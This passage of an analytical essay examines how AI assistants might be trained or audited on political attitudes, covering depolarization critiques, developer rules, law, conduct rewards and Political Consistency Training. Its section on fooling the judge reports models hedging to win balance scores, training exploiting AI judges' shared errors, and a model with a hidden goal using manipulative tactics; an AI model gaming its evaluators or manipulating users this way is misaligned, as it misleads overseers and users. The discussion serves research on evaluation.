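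A deliberating public could also help by choosing the rules for assistants. The Meta forum did some of this by asking Americans what sources chatbots should cite and whose perspectives they should present. None of its proposals in the benchmark addresses whether a chatbot should try to change anyone's political attitudes, but organizers could ask the next sample about this.

### When reducing polarization favors the status quo

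A representative sample represents each group in proportion to its size. A minority that makes up 12 percent of the population would have about 63 of the 523 seats at the 2019 event. If that minority is angry because the majority treats it unfairly, a large majority of participants might still vote for less anger.

Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, make a broader version of this objection, arguing that researchers can treat polarization as a central threat to democracy only by ignoring inequality. Political identities roughly follow social groups, and those groups have unequal power. When a group with less power demands equality, it threatens the status of those with more, who often fight back. The country then becomes more polarized because it is becoming more democratic. Their examples include the civil rights movement and Black Lives Matter.

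They also point out that when the United States was supposedly less polarized, the South was under authoritarian white rule, which both parties generally upheld. In their view, putting social cohesion ahead of equality means accepting existing inequality.

Their criticism applies directly to the feeling thermometer. A white supremacist and a campaigner for racial equality could give their opponents the same rating, and an assistant would earn the same reward for raising either rating by ten degrees.

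Kreiss and McGregor accept that polarization becomes a problem when groups stop regarding each other as legitimate, or when partisans no longer trust the other side to keep holding free and fair elections. This is a narrower worry than coldness, and a developer could measure it separately.

Defenders of depolarization can answer that people can become less hostile without giving up their cause. A campaigner for police reform might learn that many of the other party's voters also want to punish abusive officers, think better of those voters, and keep campaigning. The study by Kim and colleagues offers some evidence for this, since its conversations temporarily reduced hostility without detectably changing participants' policy opinions.

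This is a good answer about opinions but a less convincing one about action, because someone can keep an opinion and lose the anger that made them act on it. The drop in hostility that Zhu and colleagues measured also came partly from people changing their position. A developer who relies on this answer should check whether users with a grievance remain as willing to protest, donate and vote as before, and report the results for those users separately.

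Kreiss and McGregor also complain that researchers study people's perceptions of the other side without asking whether those perceptions are justified. Rewarding calibrated beliefs about opponents, rather than warmth toward them, would address part of that complaint.

Their alternative also needs someone entitled to apply it. They want platforms to aim for democracy instead of lower polarization, and they describe the Republican Party as increasingly extreme and antidemocratic. A developer who trained an assistant on that judgment would be imposing it on millions of Republicans, many of whom would say the same about Democrats. A rule about specific acts, such as refusing to accept a lost election, would be easier to defend if it applied to whichever party committed them.

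### No neutral default

If a developer tries to avoid all this by setting no civic target, the usual objection is that no option is neutral, because an assistant influences people whether or not anyone intends it to.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,912 Americans. Participants read short summaries of two events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. The summaries were all factually accurate and came either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

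| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) |
|---|---:|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

Readers of the default summaries ended up slightly more liberal than readers of Wikipedia, by 0.14 standard deviations, even though nobody had asked for a slant in those summaries. The difference was statistically significant for the whole sample but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The liberal summaries moved all three groups, while the conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives.

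This evidence is modest, since it comes from two events and a model that OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. However, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to frame many similar events in a liberal way. The comparison can't show which text was closer to neutral, because Wikipedia has a framing too and every group read a text. Other evidence is mixed. Uninstructed models shifted opinions in the DeliberationBench experiment, but Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect from the ones they tested.

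Still, the study makes it hard to claim that an assistant without a civic target leaves its users' politics untouched, so someone has to take responsibility for the default too. But that doesn't justify picking a direction, since deliberately adding a liberal framing doubled the shift from Wikipedia in this study. A developer can instead measure an unintended slant and try to reduce it, without choosing where users should end up.

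### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's published rules already seem to exclude an attitude target. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or emphasizing some viewpoints over others. The same passage tells the assistant not to try to influence users' conclusions, which would seem to rule out training for depolarization even if the agenda were OpenAI's rather than the assistant's. OpenAI also says elsewhere in the Model Spec that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

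Under the Spec, the assistant should by default respond to moral and political questions with relevant context and the strongest arguments for each position, without taking a stance. There are exceptions for fundamental rights, so it should clearly say no if a user asks whether slavery should be legal. It may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it should not try to persuade the user. An accuracy reward would therefore fit awkwardly with the Spec, because the assistant would be rewarded for changing the user's belief and not just for explaining correctly.

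The Spec also says that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is itself an agenda, because silence favors the status quo. An assistant that kept users calm by changing the subject would break this rule.

Users can still ask for persuasion. If someone writes that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change their mind, it should try. But it may not tailor political persuasion to a particular person or demographic group. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father who is leaning toward one candidate asks the assistant to change his view. It should give him relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but not arguments tailored to him. If it did tailor them, OpenAI explains, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

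Businesses that build on OpenAI's models have more freedom. For example, they can instruct a model to argue against affirmative action, and users may not know about the instruction. A civic group could probably build a depolarizing chatbot this way, as long as the chatbot didn't tailor its arguments to each user's politics.

OpenAI updated the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes listed in its release notes include clearer guidance on handling users' false premises, but none are about political persuasion.

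Anthropic relies less on detailed rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, it says it prefers to cultivate good values and judgment, and that by good values it doesn't mean a fixed set of "correct" ones. It wants Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, to give balanced information on contested political questions, and by default to keep its opinions on those questions to itself. Moving users' attitudes to a midpoint would conflict with these aims. Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgment makes a model's behavior less predictable and harder to evaluate. Outsiders would therefore also find it harder to show that a civic target had broken the rules.

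Publishing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts, using other models as judges. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79 percent of the time on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. The rules may not cover every model either. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, criticizes Anthropic for exempting some specialized models from its constitution, including those it supplies to the military.

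### What the law requires

American federal policy reaches developers mainly through government purchasing. The Office of Management and Budget oversees that purchasing, and in December 2025 its director issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), telling agencies how to carry out the executive order on "woke AI". New contracts for language models must require truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and agencies can cancel a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) implemented the memo with a letter in May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

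Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A secret midpoint target would probably violate this principle because it treats the middle position on immigration as the best one, though a disclosed target might not. Because the principle covers only intentional judgments, it also allows the kind of slant that Shu and colleagues found, but agencies may ask vendors for the results of political bias tests. The memo doesn't regulate the assistants that private citizens use.

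The European Union's AI Act applies more widely, but its conditions are hard to meet. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An assistant that kept people from voting by inventing election rules might well meet those conditions. One that flattered users into rating the other party ten degrees warmer probably would not, because it would be hard to show which decision it had changed or what significant harm had followed.

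## Rewarding how the assistant talks instead of what users come to think

A developer who wants political conversations to go better doesn't have to train for any change of attitude. The developer can reward the assistant for talking well and leave the conclusions to the user. Such a conduct reward has the form

$$r(h,y) = \sum_k w_k\, c_k(h,y)$$

where h is the conversation so far, y is the next reply, c_k is the reply's score on one quality and w_k is the weight of that quality. The obvious qualities to score are:

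- accuracy, checked against sources
- a fair statement of opposing views, in terms their supporters would accept
- acknowledgment of whatever is right in the user's point
- clear marking of what is uncertain
- equal treatment of requests from the left and the right

A judge can score equal treatment only by comparing replies to mirrored requests, such as one for the best case for admitting fewer immigrants and one for the best case for admitting more.

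A conduct score has to be based on a standard other than users' attitudes, such as a written rubric. Computing the score from the transcript alone isn't enough. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built read only the transcript, but it had learned to predict how much people's attitudes would change.

The table shows invented scores for the two replies from the running example, the complete one and the selective one that leaves out every fact favoring restriction. Suppose the complete reply also grants that arrivals rose last year and explains that economists disagree about wages. A judge gives each reply up to 2 points apiece for accuracy, opposing views, acknowledgment and uncertainty.

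| Reply | User's answer afterwards | Midpoint reward | Conduct score (out of 8) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete, user unmoved | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Complete, user now wants more restriction | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| Selective | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The conduct score for a complete reply is the same whatever the user comes to think. The assistant therefore has no direct incentive to control the user's attitude. Path-specific objectives also aim to remove this incentive. A weak incentive could return in long conversations if it is easier to give good replies to users who already agree.

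### How the manner of a conversation affects people

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a more respectful tone helps when the arguments stay the same. In October 2022, 1,574 Americans chatted online in pairs that disagreed about gun laws. In some pairs, OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested ways for one person to reword a message before sending it. One suggestion restated the other person's point, another acknowledged that people can legitimately disagree, and a third was more polite. The writer could send a suggestion, edit it or keep the original. Writers accepted about two thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

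The partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher, mainly because they felt more respected and understood. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, the willingness to respect the views of political opponents in general. The people who received the suggestions didn't rate the conversation higher, but they also became more willing to respect opponents' views. Opinions on gun laws moved a little in all the conversations, and the suggestions had no detectable effect on that movement. When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effects.

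GPT-3 was only an editor in that experiment. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel made the AI the opponent. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025, GPT-4o-mini argued against each participant's most extreme view on issues such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged that people see things differently and asked questions. A control chatbot talked about firefighters. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

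| Comparison | Warmth toward people who disagree | Opinion closer to the middle |
|---|---:|---:|
| Listening chatbot vs. firefighters | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Listening chatbot vs. blunt chatbot | 0.55 | No significant difference |

The listening chatbot's advantage over the blunt one was more than twice its advantage over the firefighter chat, so the blunt chatbot probably made people colder. This backlash did not appear when participants rated opponents on traits such as selfishness and intelligence, where the listening chatbot was 0.31 standard deviations ahead of both. People who had talked with the listening chatbot were also more willing than those who had talked with the blunt one to talk with a human who disagreed with them (0.29 standard deviations). All of these measurements came right after the conversation.

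Both chatbots changed people's opinions by about the same amount, which suggests that the arguments changed their opinions and the way the chatbots talked changed their feelings. Rewarding an assistant for good listening would therefore not stop it from persuading people if its instructions told it to argue.

### Political Consistency Training

Neither experiment trained a model on good conduct. In May 2026, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* described a method that does, called Political Consistency Training. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, built it as follows:

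1. They took about a thousand topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model kept roughly 500 with a clear divide between left and right.
2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two answers to a request for information about each topic, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. Its instructions ruled out false claims.
3. Qwen3-14B, the open model in training, answered the same request.
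4. Gemini, now acting as the judge, compared Qwen's answer with the two slanted ones. It scored the answer from 1 (as slanted as the left-wing answer) to 5 (as slanted as the right-wing one), with 3 for balance. It also scored substance from 0 to 2.
5. A formula converted both scores into points and multiplied them. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely.

| Answer | Points for balance | Points for substance | Reward |
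|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced, with a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Mildly slanted, with a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, but ends by calling the issue complex | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced, but says almost nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the formula added the points instead of multiplying them, the empty answer would get 4 points and tie with the strongly slanted one.

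The researchers mixed in another 500 requests that asked how good or bad a particular left-wing or right-wing position was. For these, the reward depended only on how directly and substantively the model did what the user asked.

They then tested the model on 50 matched pairs of subjects, such as immigration reform and border security, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Its average score for treating both sides with the same rhetoric rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Both new scores were higher than those of any commercial model in the comparison, though developers have since released newer models. With three other judges, its rhetoric score was between 45.2 and 59.8 percent.

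These are large gains from about a thousand training requests. But the study had no human participants and scored only single replies, so it does not show how the trained model would affect people who talk with it.

Anthropic already rewards its commercial models for how they talk. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", in which reinforcement learning rewards replies that better match a written list of traits. One trait is to discuss politics so that nobody could identify Claude as liberal or conservative. Another is to avoid rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views. Anthropic has trained models on such traits since early 2024.

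The case for rewarding conduct depends on four assumptions, all of which need some qualification: a judge can recognize good conduct, people who disagree about politics can agree on what it is, good conduct won't leave users misinformed, and choosing it isn't an indirect way of choosing users' attitudes.

### Fooling the judge

A model can look balanced by hedging everything. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, had the highest score among the commercial models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* for treating both sides with the same rhetoric (48.6 percent) and the lowest for helpfulness (24.4 percent). Scoring both qualities discourages hedging, but only if the judge detects it. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, acting as a judge, sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did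 not engage with the request.

AI judges agree with one another fairly well. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human raters agreed 85 percent of the time in a similar test. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if the judges make the same mistakes, and training will tend to produce responses that exploit those mistakes.

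Good conduct scores also tell us little about how much an assistant influences people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the public policy experiments, Gemini 3 Pro tried to move participants toward an assigned position. One version was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The other had the same hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone. The first used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies and the second in 8.8 percent. Both changed more beliefs than static information cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions.

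A judge that counted those tactics would have rated the second version much better, but it was only about as persuasive as the first. Perhaps ordinary arguments produced most of the persuasion in both versions, in which case the extra tactics were pointless as well as objectionable. Either way, a developer who wants to know how an assistant affects its users has to measure changes in what those users think.

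### Who writes the list of virtues

People who agree that an assistant should be fair may still disagree about what fairness requires. Suppose a user asks how good border security is, and the assistant gives equal space to its benefits and drawbacks. Under the training rubric in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, this counts as dodging the request and earns 1 or 2 points out of 5. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 tell it to end one-sided arguments with opposing perspectives. With those instructions added, Opus 4.7's score for using the same rhetoric on both sides rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent. A developer has to choose between the rubric's policy and Anthropic's, and both are defensible.

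The choice of test also matters. Opus 4.7 scored 90 percent on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which mainly checks whether a model helps both sides equally. A company could truthfully publish either the 90 or the 39.3. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

Some rubrics also reward more than their names suggest. The researchers tested their trained model with a helpfulness rubric that gave credit for emotional appeals and measured "whether a reader would be convinced". A developer who used that rubric as a reward would be training the model to persuade.

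Governments also take an interest in the list. Fortune (2025) reported that the executive order on "woke AI" named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as threats to reliable AI, and that the White House's AI czar, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. A developer that wants government contracts has an incentive to define fairness however the current administration prefers.

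Supporters and opponents of immigration can probably agree that an assistant should describe both positions accurately, even though they will never agree on what users should think. To check for accuracy, a developer could show replies to supporters of each side and ask whether the replies state their case as they would. These people would judge the replies without anyone trying to change their opinion of immigration.

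### When balance misleads

False balance means giving a weak claim as much weight as a strong one. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* lists it among the biases its judge should look for, yet the paper's reward is highest for an answer halfway between left-wing and right-wing. Suppose a user asks about the baseless claim that officials throw away most mail ballots. An answer that plainly says the evidence is against the claim might seem mildly left-wing to the judge and get 6 points, while one that finds merit on both sides might get 12.

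The researchers reply that their method targets only the contested gap between the two framings and leaves consensus positions alone. Banning false claims from the slanted answers helps, but a slanted answer can still cast doubt on a sound finding using only true statements, which moves the halfway point away from the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that any asymmetry in the slanted answers carries over into what the trained model treats as balanced. When they audited those answers, they found that Gemini produced pairs different enough to use for 97.6 percent of topics, compared with 44.6 percent for GPT-5.5. They did not test whether the best-supported answer lay between the two answers in each pair.

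A safer design would check accuracy first and score balance only where evidence leaves the question open. In the running example, the arrival figure needs only a correct answer. On wages, the assistant should give the range of expert estimates. Only the question of whether the country should admit fewer immigrants calls for the best case on each side. The developer would still have to decide which questions evidence can settle, just as it has to decide what goes in the answer key for an accuracy target.

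### The attitude target by the back door

Suppose a developer reads Hruschka and Appel and adds good listening to the rubric because it makes people warmer toward their opponents. The reward still scores only conduct, but the developer chose that conduct for its effect on attitudes. A more determined developer could train assistants with many different sets of weights, measure how users feel after talking with each one, and keep the best set:

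$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{w}\; \Delta(w)$$

Here Δ(w) is the average effect on warmth of an assistant trained with weights w. With five qualities, this is an outcome reward with five adjustable numbers. It is much cruder than a reward computed for each reply, because it can't be used to learn which stories make which users warmer. But it would still put more weight on whatever increases warmth, including acknowledgment that verges on flattery.

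One reply is that the effects of conduct can be a good reason to choose it, as when a teacher explains things clearly so that students learn more. This is convincing for accuracy, which leads users to hold better-supported beliefs. For warmth, the reply still leaves open why the developer should decide how users feel about a political party.

A stronger reply is to ask whether the developer would keep each quality even if it made users slightly colder toward the other party. The developer would keep accuracy and a fair statement of opposing views, but probably not a show of listening at the end of every message, unless it also helped the assistant understand the request.

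Avoiding harm is another legitimate reason to shape how an assistant talks. Hruschka and Appel suggest that safeguards should cover how a model communicates as well as what it says, since a blunt chatbot might increase hostility. Developers who rule out a manner that makes people more hostile can still choose among many others on other grounds, whereas searching for the manner that makes people warmest means choosing only by feeling thermometer ratings.

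### Rewarding conduct and auditing attitudes

In a mixed design, a developer can reward only the assistant's conduct in training and still measure users' attitudes. Before a release, consenting participants talk with either the new version or a control, and the developer compares their beliefs, warmth and policy opinions, overall and by party. DeliberationBench could be one such audit. The developer uses the results to help decide whether to release the version, but never as labels for a reward model.

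The audit would catch influence that a conduct judge misses. It has to cover the places where people will use the assistant, because Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. It also needs a large sample. If thermometer ratings vary as much as they did in the synthetic contact experiment, the developer would need about 1,700 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-degree change.

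A bad result should lead to an investigation, not automatic rejection. The truthful assistant in the Senate vote example made its user 8 degrees colder toward the other party by answering a question correctly. A rule against any cooling would reject that assistant and turn the audit into a warmth target. The developer should read the transcripts to find out whether the drop in warmth came from accurate information or from something else, such as a sneering tone.

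The main weakness of the mixed design is that monitoring a measure is hard to separate from optimizing it. If the developer changes the rubric each time an audit shows a drop in warmth, then after ten changes the developer has in effect chosen the final version based on warmth.

Part of the problem is statistical. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that analysts who repeatedly adjust a model after checking it against the same test data can end up fitting it to chance patterns in that data. An audit that always uses the same panel of people or the same policy proposals has this problem. Under the paper's remedy, when a result from the training data also holds in the test data, the analyst learns only that it does.

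For audits that report only pass or fail, they give a simple bound. After k audits there are at most 2^k possible sequences of results. If the next analysis would mislead the developer with probability at most β after any given sequence, the overall probability that it misleads is at most

$$2^k \beta$$

With an error rate β of one in a million, ten earlier audits raise the bound only to about one in a thousand. With the usual error rate of 5 percent, the bound exceeds 1 after five audits, which makes it useless. Reporting detailed scores would make it useless even sooner.

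Recruiting new participants for every audit solves the statistical problem, but Goodhart's law still applies. If the surviving version raises thermometer ratings by flattering users, it will raise the new participants' ratings in the same way.

The audit's usefulness therefore depends on what the developer does with versions that fail. Suppose 20 percent of candidate versions have a hidden flaw, and the audit fails 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the sound ones. If the developer replaces every failure with a fresh candidate, only about 5 percent of the versions that pass will be flawed. If the developer instead adjusts each failure just enough to pass, every flawed version eventually passes with its flaw intact, and the share returns to 20 percent.

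Discarding a version is expensive, and ignoring what a failed audit reveals wastes information. A reasonable compromise is to allow changes that the developer can justify as better conduct, such as removing a sneering tone, and to set a limit on revisions in advance. An outside group could then run the final audit with new participants and questions the developer has never seen, and publish how many earlier versions failed.
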